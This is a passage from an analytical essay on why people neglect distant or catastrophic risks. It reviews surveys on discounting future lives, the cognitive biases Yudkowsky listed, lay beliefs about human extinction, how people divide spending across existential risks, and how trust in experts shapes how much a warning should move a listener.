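Much of the discounting happens in the first five years. If people discounted at a steady rate, each further five years would multiply the number of lives by 2.3, and the median respondent would demand about 17 million lives in 100 years for one today. A β of 0.5 with a δ of 0.97 comes much closer to the actual responses, giving 2.3, 4.3 and 42 lives at the three delays. That β would be a stronger present bias than Cheung and colleagues estimated for any kind of reward.

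Coleman and DeSteno found a similar result in a more recent American study, *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*. They asked 672 people whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2. So Americans leaned against a hundredfold gain when the alternative was to help somebody now, while British respondents readily took a two-hundredfold gain when the benefits of both policies came in the future. The surveys differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it is what one would expect if people give special weight to lives they can save today.

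Some of that weight may have little to do with impatience, since a respondent may feel a particular duty to people who are already ill. Respondents in Cropper and colleagues' surveys also gave reasons for their choices that bear on how much of the discount is about time.

### Whether "later" means "less certain"

The main weakness of these experiments is that respondents may read "in 50 years" as "probably never", because governments cancel programmes and circumstances change. If people value a distant benefit less for that reason, delay has lowered their estimate of the chance of success (q or r in the inequality), and w(T) may be close to 1. Barnfield thinks this uncertainty is the most likely explanation for his results, and Jacobs and Matthews had drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier American experiment.

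Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives now to explain why in their own words. In the Washington area, where the delays were 25 to 100 years, 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, which sounds like time preference. But 31 per cent said that technology would provide other ways of saving people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future was uncertain. Together, those two reasons account for almost half of the answers. Someone who expects a cure by 2090 thinks people then will need less help, which isn't the same as discounting their lives.

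An experimenter can try to rule out this reading by telling respondents how likely each policy is to work. The Finnish survey roughly did this by including a description of those odds. Its penalty of 3.7 points for a delay of 20 to 30 years is well below the 10 points that older British respondents, who weren't told the odds, took off between delays of 10 and 30 years. Stating the odds may have removed some of the doubt. But the Finns also had seven features to weigh, which would tend to reduce the effect of any one of them, and respondents may not believe the odds a survey gives them.

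Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, tried to separate impatience from dislike of risk within each person. They object to two common measures. One asks people how willing they are to give up something today to benefit more later, but respondents may give whatever answer makes them look good. The other offers a series of choices between money now and more money later, but a person who takes the money now may be impatient or may dislike the risk of waiting.

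Their alternative is the convex time budget, the method behind the 220 estimates that Imai and colleagues collected. Respondents make 24 choices, each among six combinations of an earlier and a later payment. Two of the six put all the money on one date and the other four split it. A person who receives x₁ today and x₂ after k days gets a value of

x₁^α + βδ^k × x₂^α

The exponent α measures attitude to risk. When α = 1, the person cares only about the total after discounting the later payment, so they put all the money on whichever date offers the better deal. When α is below 1, a second dollar on the same date is worth less than the first, so the person prefers to split the money between the two dates. The researchers estimate α from how people respond when the return for waiting changes but the delay stays fixed, and δ from how they respond when the delay gets longer.

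This procedure separates patience from dislike of risk (α), but not from doubt that the later payment will arrive, so the problem in the policy surveys remains. If a person suspects that every extra day brings a small, constant chance of never seeing the money, the method would record her as impatient, because a constant risk of loss looks just like a lower δ. The delays are also only weeks long, so the procedure can't show whether someone who trusts a payment next month would trust a government programme in 2080.

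### Whether patience changes policy views

If impatience were a major reason the public resists long-term policies, patient people should support those policies more. Bechtel and colleagues tested this with two American samples. In the first, 4,075 people chose whether households should pay for repairs to local water pipes in equal instalments over five years or in payments that started low and rose. People with above-median patience were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose equal instalments, as expected if the measure of patience works.

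In the second sample, which answered questions about larger matters, the measure did not predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, removing carbon from the air with technology, cutting public spending to control debt, or investing in education and skills. The simple question about willingness to wait did predict support for long-term policies. But it also predicted support for paid maternity leave, which the researchers had included as a check because it has no long delay. People who say they are willing to make sacrifices may just like to agree with worthy proposals.

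A poor measure can also hide a correlation. The convex time budget is hard to answer, and in a follow-up survey only 40 per cent of respondents correctly answered all four questions about how it worked. The researchers also had to drop the 16 per cent who never split the money, some of whom may have been the most impatient. Even so, the water-pipe result suggests that the measure picks up something real that has little to do with opinions about the climate.

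Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, argues that comparing patient and impatient people is the wrong test, because they also differ in age, income and much else. He looked instead for people whose view of the future had changed, and chose new parents. He used a panel of 9,500 American adults who answered the same survey in 2010, 2012 and 2014. During that time, 187 of them had or adopted a first child. He compared the change in the new parents' views with the change among similar people who remained childless.

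Becoming a parent raised support for immediate climate action by 4.3 percentage points, with estimates from 2.6 to 6.1 depending on the method. The effect began to fade after about two years. People who already had children showed no such shift, which makes it less likely that a campaign aimed at families caused it, and support had not been rising among future parents before the birth. However, an increase of 4.3 percentage points among 187 people represents only about eight people.

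The survey question is also a problem, because its options ran from saying that climate change isn't happening to saying that it is an established and serious problem that needs immediate action. A new mother who moves up this scale may have become more worried about 2060, or more convinced that the scientists are right. If she cares more about 2060, it may be because somebody she loves will be alive then. In that case, her child has raised L in the inequality, the size of the loss as she counts it, and w(T) may not have changed. Gazmararian accepts most of this, since his definition of a time horizon includes a sense of responsibility for future generations as well as a discount rate. Other surveys don't suggest that parents are more patient in general. Barnfield found no difference, and Cropper and colleagues found that people with young children discounted lives 25 or more years away more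 steeply than other people did.

Gazmararian also ran two experiments to test whether a longer time horizon explained the change. In the first, half of 2,006 American adults read a short message that told them to think about their children, or to imagine having some. They then reported being more willing to make sacrifices for the next generation, by 0.17 standard deviations, and more willing to pay higher taxes to fight climate change. But the two questions are nearly the same. Both ask about giving something up today to benefit the next generation, in the second case by paying more tax, so one would expect the answers to move together.

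In the stricter second experiment, about half of 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children, and unrelated questions separated this exercise from the measures that followed. Their time horizons lengthened by 0.11 standard deviations, and support for climate policy rose by less than in the first experiment. Gazmararian calculates that longer time horizons account for a modest part of the rise. But his main measure in this experiment is the same question about giving something up today that Bechtel and colleagues found to predict support for maternity leave. His results make it plausible that caring more about the future changes some people's views on climate policy, but they don't show that impatience is what keeps most people from supporting it.

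### Sympathy for future people

Americans say they should look far ahead. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, asked about 600 people how many future generations we should consider when we make collective decisions, counting 25 years as one generation. The fifth or so of respondents who had shown equally strong concern for the near and distant future on another test gave an average of 19 generations, and everyone else gave 9. For government decisions, the averages were 14 and 8.

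Even eight generations is 200 years. But the averages probably exaggerate what a typical person thinks, because a few respondents gave very large numbers. The standard deviation among the majority was 17, nearly twice the mean. Respondents were also told at the start of the question that most of them share an obligation to protect the world for future generations, which is more likely to have raised their answers than lowered them.

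In another of the surveys, people rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Among the majority, average concern stayed at 1 or above for seven generations and fell to 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues describe concern beyond the seventh generation as near zero, which overstates the change, because 0.92 is almost a third of the maximum and 1 is only a labeled point on the scale. But when people had to divide a fixed amount of concern among the generations, they gave more than half of it to the present one.

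Coleman and DeSteno measured feelings directly. They asked 399 people to imagine a woman called Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either in 2022 or in 2047. People felt less distress about the later accident, by 0.23 standard deviations, although they expected Mary to be in about as much pain. In a second study, which replaced the broken ankle with a respiratory illness, the gap in distress was 0.28 standard deviations. People may have expected slightly less pain in the future, however. They rated it about 0.15 standard deviations lower in both studies, and neither sample was large enough to rule out a small real difference. A further study that asked only about pain found no difference.

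Weaker sympathy for future people had only a small effect on donations. In the third study, 2,448 people decided how much of $20 to give to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decisions of five participants drawn at random. Half read that donations would help people with respiratory illnesses today, and half read that they would help such people 200 years from now. The first group gave an average of $10.50 and the second gave $9.89. The second group gave only 6 per cent less, although the gap in empathy between the groups (0.34 standard deviations) was larger than in the first two studies.

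Coleman and DeSteno conclude that the fall in empathy explains the fall in donations. But they measured empathy after people had decided what to give, and someone who has just kept most of the $20 has a reason to report less empathy. In a final study, the gap in empathy disappeared when people spent 30 seconds picturing the future sufferer's face and the sounds she made. The researchers didn't ask anyone to picture a present-day sufferer in the same detail, so the exercise may raise empathy for everybody. If it works mainly for future people, part of the apparent effect of time comes from difficulty in imagining them.

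### A low weight or no weight

The size of the delay effect depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In the British experiment, each further decade of delay reduced support for a policy by between 2 and 5 percentage points. Donors applied a total discount of 6 per cent for a delay of 200 years. The effect was far larger when the alternative was to save lives today. Cropper's median respondent valued a life saved 25 years from now at a sixth of a life saved today. Someone who heard an expert put a risk at 6 per cent but believed it was 1 per cent would be discounting the warning by the same proportion. But the discount in Cropper's study includes any allowance people made for new technology and broken promises, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the median person's pure time preference.

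Most respondents gave some weight to the distant future. In Cropper's surveys, at every delay from 5 to 100 years, more people chose the future programme as the number of lives it would save went up. About 10 per cent chose it even when it would save fewer lives than the programme that started now.

A large minority came closer to ignoring the future altogether. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 4,000 lives in 25 years, 38 per cent chose the 100. When the alternative was 7,000 lives in 100 years, 47 per cent chose the 100. Some of these people may have thought that medicine would save the 7,000 anyway, but others seem to have been unwilling to give up present lives for any number of future ones. Kahneman's sentence may describe them fairly well, but it doesn't describe the other half of the sample, as it should if the limit were built into every human brain.

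All of these surveys described a distant outcome and asked people to make a decision about it. They can measure how much weight people give to the future once it is described to them, but not how often people think about the distant future unprompted.

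## Dangers that are hard to picture or have never happened

Delay can't explain why people neglect a danger that could strike tomorrow. A house beside a river may be as likely to flood this year as in any later year, yet its owner may still not buy insurance. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this neglect that don't involve a preference for the present. These mechanisms lower the credence q or the felt loss L in the inequality, or stop the person from making the comparison at all, and the weight w(T) can stay at 1 in each case.

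In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described about ten such mechanisms in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He noted that the psychology of existential risk had no experimental literature yet, so he argued from experiments on other subjects, such as floods, gambles and drowning birds. Other researchers have since tested a few of his suggestions in studies about human extinction itself.

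### Availability

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called availability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking people whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. More words have R as their third letter, but most people chose the first, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park".

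The same habit distorts estimates of danger. In a 1978 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. News coverage could also explain why anthrax frightens people more than influenza, the comparison Gilbert used.

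But people in the 1978 experiment greatly overestimated rare causes of death. So availability leads people to neglect only the rare dangers that nobody reports or remembers. A vivid detail can raise concern even when it narrows the danger. Business students who were about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but a separate group would pay only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. The whole-trip policy also covered the flight home, but a bomb on a particular flight is easier to picture. Delay can't explain the difference, because both groups faced the same trip on the same dates.

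Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. The closest call may have been the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which perhaps left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American in two surveys put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 per cent. A recent survey of 80 specialists found a median of 6 per cent. So ordinary people, when asked, give estimates close to the specialists' or higher.

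These estimates may not be very stable. One of the American surveys that produced the 5 per cent figure didn't mention any causes of extinction. In another, the question listed nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic, and the median was 12 per cent among people with no training in probability. The researchers didn't vary the list at random, so the samples may have differed, but availability would predict a higher estimate when the question supplies examples. If that is the reason, people who never hear the list may rarely think about extinction, even though they give a high number when a survey asks for one.

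### Learning from experience

People can learn the odds of a danger by reading them or from experience. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared the two using gambles. Some participants read the odds, while others worked them out by sampling outcomes. Those who read the odds tended to give rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled tended to give them too little, partly because a short run of samples often doesn't include the rare outcome.

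Suppose many towns on different rivers each have a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, and everyone in them has lived there for 30 years. The chance that a town has had no flood in that time is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. If people estimate the risk only from what they have seen, about three-quarters of them will put it at zero, and the rest will put it at nearly 4 per cent a year, on average. The average of all their estimates is the correct 1 per cent, but most people underestimate the danger.

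Studies of floods fit this pattern. Yudkowsky cites Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that after dams and levees made floods less frequent, people took fewer precautions, and the damage from each flood rose so much that average yearly damage went up.

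Elke Weber, a psychologist who had worked with Hertwig, applied the argument to global warming in 2006. She argued that most people learned about it from statistics and that their own experience of the weather gave them little reason for alarm. Their lack of alarm could also look like present bias, because a harm due in 2060 is both far off and one that nobody has experienced. But if lack of experience is the problem, a flood should make people more careful even though the next flood is no closer than before, which present bias would not lead us to expect.

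An expert's warning is a description, and in Hertwig's study, people who read a description tended to overweight rare outcomes. Experience can therefore explain why people neglect warnings only if they set the expert's number aside and rely on what they have seen. They might do that because they don't trust the expert or have forgotten the number.

### Treating a small chance as zero

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, argued that many people ignore a risk if its probability is below some threshold. For them, q in the inequality is then zero, so no loss is large enough to make them pay.

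His main evidence came from homeowners who didn't insure against floods or earthquakes. Yudkowsky writes that people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies bring the price far below the expected loss. Present bias doesn't easily explain this. If a $50 premium covers an expected loss of $100 over the coming year, a β of 0.75 cuts the benefit to $75, which is still more than the premium. The homeowner may instead expect the government to pay for repairs, or doubt that the insurer will. She may also intend to buy the policy next month, in which case a small present bias can delay the purchase for years.

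One way to test for a threshold is to state the same risk over a longer period. A 1 per cent chance of a flood each year is a 26 per cent chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Both figures describe the same risk, but someone who ignores a 1 per cent chance may take notice of a 26 per cent chance. Robert Meyer and Kunreuther recommend presenting risks this way in *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), their book on why people underprepare for disasters. If it works, people become more willing to act when they look further ahead, whereas we would expect the opposite if remoteness were the obstacle.

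The threshold explanation fits extinction less well. About three-quarters of respondents in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or more, and many gave much higher figures. Despite these answers, they may still behave as if the chance were zero.

### Construal-level theory

According to construal-level theory, developed by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about things that feel further away in time, place, social relation or likelihood. A person may think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it she thinks about what to wear and how to get there. The theory suggests that people picture a distant catastrophe only vaguely, which might make it less frightening. A rare danger that could strike tomorrow also counts as distant, because it is unlikely.

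Hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, though many were small. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory's central claim with 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined actions in near or far circumstances, such as tomorrow or next year, and chose whether to describe each action by its purpose or by how someone performs it. Locking a door, for example, could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more abstract people's choices were in the far condition.

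| Distance | Original experiment | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No single original | 0.03 |
| Social relation | No single original | −0.27 |

Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. Moving the actions from tomorrow to next year changed an average of about a third of one answer out of 19. Social relation had the opposite effect to the one predicted, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tended to be more flattering, and people chose the flattering descriptions for those close to them. The effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for this.

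Other replications have also failed. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tried twice to reproduce the finding that people picture unlikely events more abstractly, using samples several times larger than the originals, and failed both times. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate with larger samples.

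In a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory object that the 78-laboratory project included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the language used. They also criticise some of the translations and argue that the near and far conditions were confusing or too weak. Their reanalysis and a new experiment both show an effect of time.

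Inattention probably isn't the main problem. About 17 per cent of participants failed a comprehension check, and leaving them out didn't change the estimate for time, although the interval around it widened slightly and now included zero. The complaint about weak conditions is harder to dismiss, at least for catastrophes decades away, because the longest delay was only a year. The new estimate for time rose to 0.12 after the researchers allowed for the flattering descriptions, so there may well be a small real effect. But the experiment measured how abstractly people described everyday actions. The theory can explain neglect of a disaster only if abstraction also reduces concern, and the reduction must be large if distance has only a slight effect on abstraction.

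### Whether climate change feels distant

Campaigners adopted the idea that psychological distance helps explain public inaction, and many tried to make climate change feel closer. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed opinion polls and research on whether this works, and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. This contradicts the claim by van der Linden and colleagues that most people see it as distant.

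The review, as quoted in the trade magazine Lab Manager, also found "no consistent evidence" that a feeling of distance hinders climate action, because studies had produced mixed results. Attempts to make climate change feel closer didn't reliably lead people to do more.

These results don't rule out a role for distance. Someone can think that climate change has begun and still see the collapse of an ice sheet as a problem for another century. A general question about whether climate change is happening now would miss this. Making a danger feel closer may also change people's feelings without changing what they do. Coleman and DeSteno closed the gap in empathy with a short imagination exercise, but getting someone to replace a boiler is much harder. Still, little evidence supports campaigns that rely on making climate change feel closer.

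### Insensitivity to the number of victims

People also tend to respond weakly to the size of a harm. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people react to the image of a single exhausted bird, which is the same whatever the total.

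The pattern also holds for human deaths. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled. If payments always rose at that rate, people would pay about 65 per cent more to prevent ten times as many deaths. They would pay about seven times as much to prevent a disaster that killed all 8 billion people alive as to prevent one that killed a million, although it would kill 8,000 times as many. This extends one result far beyond the range tested, but it shows how strongly insensitivity to scale could shrink L in the inequality. The reduction would be the same whether the disaster was a century away or due next week.

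People respond more to scale when they can compare numbers. Barnfield's respondents saw two policies side by side and paid close attention to the number of lives saved, whereas each person in the bird study saw only one number. Public warnings are usually more like the bird study, since an expert describes one danger at a time.

### How bad extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates the number of deaths from the loss of humanity's future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of it in a survey. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and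 second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths, while someone who cares mainly about the future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people but not from losing everyone. The researchers described people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

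Participants read one of five versions. One was about zebras instead of humans, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction. In a fourth, survivors would have a very long and much happier future. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

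| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Very long and happy future | 77 | 67 |

The reminder roughly doubled the percentage in both countries. It didn't give people a reason to discount the future less, so part of the low figure without a prompt must come from people not thinking about the future. The researchers also think sympathy for the victims draws attention to the immediate deaths. The zebra result supports this, but the evidence from sterilisation is weaker because the difference from the unprompted version wasn't statistically significant in the American sample.

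The reminder gave participants a strong hint about what the researchers considered important, though, and half of the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first step. Some may have discounted the future steeply, and others may think that people who never exist lose nothing. Philosophers disagree about that, so choosing the first step isn't necessarily a mistake. People who named existential risk as their most important cause overwhelmingly chose the second step (24 out of 28 without a prompt), but they had presumably thought about the question before.

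This finding can't explain much neglect by itself. Even if people count only immediate deaths, extinction is still the deadliest event possible, and a disaster that killed 80 per cent of humanity would be nearly as bad. Indifference doesn't explain most people's neglect either. Yudkowsky had noticed that when extinction comes up, people sometimes say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, but in Schubert and colleagues' first survey, 78 per cent of Americans called extinction bad. In Coleman and colleagues' later surveys in the two countries, between 66 and 70 per cent called it bad and fewer than 10 per cent called it good.

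### Why extinction isn't the top priority

Most people in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought extinction was bad, fairly likely and at least partly preventable. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. People in another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, ahead of only transport and car crashes and behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People may agree that something is the highest priority when they aren't asked to compare it with other issues.

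Part of the reason may be that people think society is already doing a lot. The median American guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks, which would be about two trillion dollars a year and is almost certainly far too high. But the median respondent wanted the world to spend 11 per cent, so this belief can't be the full explanation.

The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before it deserved the top place. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, well above people's estimates of the actual chance. Steady discounting might account for some of the gap. With δ at 0.97, a disaster equally likely in any of the next hundred years keeps about 31 per cent of its weight, so a person would require it to be about three times as probable as an immediate disaster. Insensitivity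 to scale could also raise the required probability.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans suggests that people have trouble taking the scale of a disaster into account. Half of them first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about human extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The dates were the same for both groups, so timing doesn't explain the difference. The drop is large, but if only the number of deaths mattered, a threat to everyone would need just one eight-thousandth the probability of a threat to the city.

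The lower requirement didn't change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, in a second experiment, didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5. The practice examples may have made people more comfortable with small probabilities.

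People's priorities seem less fixed than Coleman and colleagues suggest they may be. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people who were given no special exercise averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. That difference is far larger than the effect of either exercise. People may have no settled priorities about extinction, and may answer partly according to the questions they have just seen. The researchers also didn't test whether people care more about helping those who are suffering now, which could explain much of the ranking.

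### Dividing effort between several risks

People who do decide to act can still put their effort in the wrong place. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave 2,072 Americans an imaginary $100 million to divide between three independent extinction risks. Each participant knew the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. The aim was to survive all three, so what mattered was the product of the three survival probabilities:

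S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk if nothing is spent on it, v is the amount spent on it, and a is how much each dollar raises that chance. An extra dollar spent on one risk raises S by S × a divided by the current chance of surviving that risk. So if a is the same for two risks, the next dollar should go to the one that humanity is less likely to survive.

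Suppose there are only two risks, with survival chances of 50 and 90 per cent, and spending the whole budget on either risk would raise its survival chance by 8 percentage points. Humanity starts with a 45 per cent chance of surviving both. Spending everything on the first risk raises this to 52.2 per cent, while an even split raises it to only 50.8.

Participants spread their money too evenly and paid too little attention to which risks were most likely to kill everyone. They did better at favouring risks that responded well to spending. Describing the money as raising the chance of survival, instead of lowering the chance of disaster, didn't improve their choices. Telling them by what factor the full budget would multiply each survival chance didn't help either, and 59 per cent of those told failed the attention check.

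The mistake would probably do less harm in reality than in the experiment, where some survival chances were as low as 1 per cent. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 95 per cent chance of surviving another, the difference hardly affects where the next dollar should go. Spreading money evenly also makes more sense when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge it often does. Because participants had to spend the whole budget on extinction risks, their choices don't help explain why societies spend so little on such risks. The descriptions gave no dates, so impatience can't account for the errors.

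Many of Yudkowsky's other suggestions still rest on experiments about other subjects. He thought films might shape people's expectations of AI, that hindsight makes past disasters look easier to prevent than they were, and that people take their cue from the calm of those around them. In the experiment behind the last suggestion, 75 per cent of participants who were alone in a room filling with smoke left to report it, but only 10 per cent did so when two actors in the room ignored it. A similar misreading of other people may affect climate policy. Van Valkengoed told Grist, an environmental news site, that the myth of climate change as a distant worry could be one reason people underestimate how concerned everyone else is.

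## Trust in the people who give the warning

Participants in Hertwig's gambling study could take the stated odds at face value because the experimenters had set them. No one sets the odds of a pandemic or a nuclear war, so a listener has to decide how far to believe an expert's figure. That decision determines the credence q that appears in the inequality, and it need not depend on when the disaster is expected.

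### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a consistent person would revise a credence on hearing a warning. It is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the warning = likelihood ratio × odds before the warning

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 99. If she thinks the experts are three times as likely to give this warning when the danger is real as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 3), the warning raises her odds to 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. If she thinks they are thirty times as likely, her odds rise to 30 to 99, or about 23 per cent.

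Two people who care equally about the future can therefore respond very differently to the same warning. Suppose prevention costs 1 and the disaster would cost 100 in 30 years' time, with w(30) at 0.40 and r at 0.5. The left side of the inequality is then 20 times the credence. At a credence of 3 per cent it is about 0.6, so the person refuses to pay. At 23 per cent it is about 4.7, so the person pays, and would do so even with a β of 0.75. Going from the higher credence to the lower reduces the left side as much as 68 years of discounting at a δ of 0.97.

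### Competence, honesty, motive and independence

The ratio depends on what the listener thinks of the source. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, write that people place more trust in those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. Similarity can build trust because a listener who shares an expert's interests has less reason to fear manipulation.

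The table shows how a listener who starts at 1 per cent should respond to four experts. The percentages for how often they warn are invented.

| The listener's view of the expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Credence after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and disinterested | 90% | 3% | 30 | 23% |
| A poor judge of the evidence | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3% |
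| Skilled, but gains from raising alarms | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3% |
| Says the same whatever the evidence | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% |

A warning from the poor judge and one from the expert who gains from alarm are equally strong evidence of danger. Silence from the poor judge halves the odds of danger, but silence from the expert who gains from alarm divides them by seven, because that expert rarely fails to warn of a real danger. A warning from the expert in the last row carries no information, whether that expert is lying or just dogmatic.

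A warning's credibility also depends on whether the person giving it stands to gain or lose by it. Critics say that scientists who warn of disaster want research grants, publicity, sales or a political victory, and any of these motives would make false alarms more likely. But an oil company's scientist who warns about climate change is speaking against her employer's interest, so a listener should give her warning more weight than one from an equally skilled campaigner.

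A listener can trust every expert in a group and still doubt that they reached their views independently. If ten experts give independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, which would raise a listener's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. If nine of them are repeating the first, the combined ratio is still 3, and the estimate should rise only to about 3 per cent.

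Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose two experts would each warn 90 per cent of the time about a real danger and 30 per cent of the time about an imaginary one, but the second copies the first half the time. Once the first has warned, the second will warn with a probability of 95 per cent if the danger is real and 65 per cent if it isn't. The second warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may be in this position without anyone copying deliberately, so a long list of signatures can be weaker evidence than it looks. (Disagreement among experts raises further problems.)

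### Which doubts people have

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey on this subject, measured several of these doubts separately. Average trust among its 71,922 respondents was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint.

People doubted scientists' motives and honesty more than their skill. Competence scored 4.02; 78 per cent of respondents called scientists qualified and 5 per cent called them unqualified. Integrity scored 3.58, and 11 per cent thought most scientists were dishonest. Benevolence scored 3.55, and 15 per cent thought most scientists were unconcerned about people's well-being. Openness scored lowest, at 3.33, and only 42 per cent believed that scientists pay attention to other people's views. None of the four dimensions covers independence, so the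 survey can't show how many people think scientists merely echo one another.

Answers about research priorities also showed suspicion of motives. Respondents tended to think that military technology gets more priority in science than it should, and those who thought so trusted scientists less.

Whether these scores count as high depends partly on the threshold used. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* opens by calling trust in scientists "brittle", and cites a 2018 figure that only 18 per cent of the world's population had high trust in them. Cologna and colleagues call their average of 3.62 "moderately high", though it lies between the points labelled "neither high nor low" and "somewhat high". Their survey asked about scientists in general, so it could miss large differences between fields, such as when someone trusts cancer researchers but distrusts climatologists.

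The survey may also overstate trust. It was conducted online in almost every country, and about a quarter of those who reached its second attention check failed it and were excluded. People who deeply distrust scientists may be less willing to finish a questionnaire from them. Still, it seems unlikely that most people think scientists are frauds, and governments in many countries where trust is high have done little about the dangers scientists warn of.

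Low trust can also be reasonable. Cologna and colleagues mention unethical experiments that scientists carried out on non-white people, which have made some groups less willing to take part in research. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, object to treating low public trust as a deficit at all.

### How trust is lost

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied public attitudes to nuclear power, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust. He denied that they came from public ignorance or irrationality.

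His evidence was that bad news about nuclear power affected people's reported trust much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same with 396 people in Britain and news about genetically modified food.

A rational person could show the same asymmetry. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year and a badly run one has a 10 per cent chance. An accident is ten times as likely at the badly run plant, so one accident multiplies the odds that a plant is badly run by ten. A year without an accident is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant, so it would take about 24 safe years to cancel out one accident.

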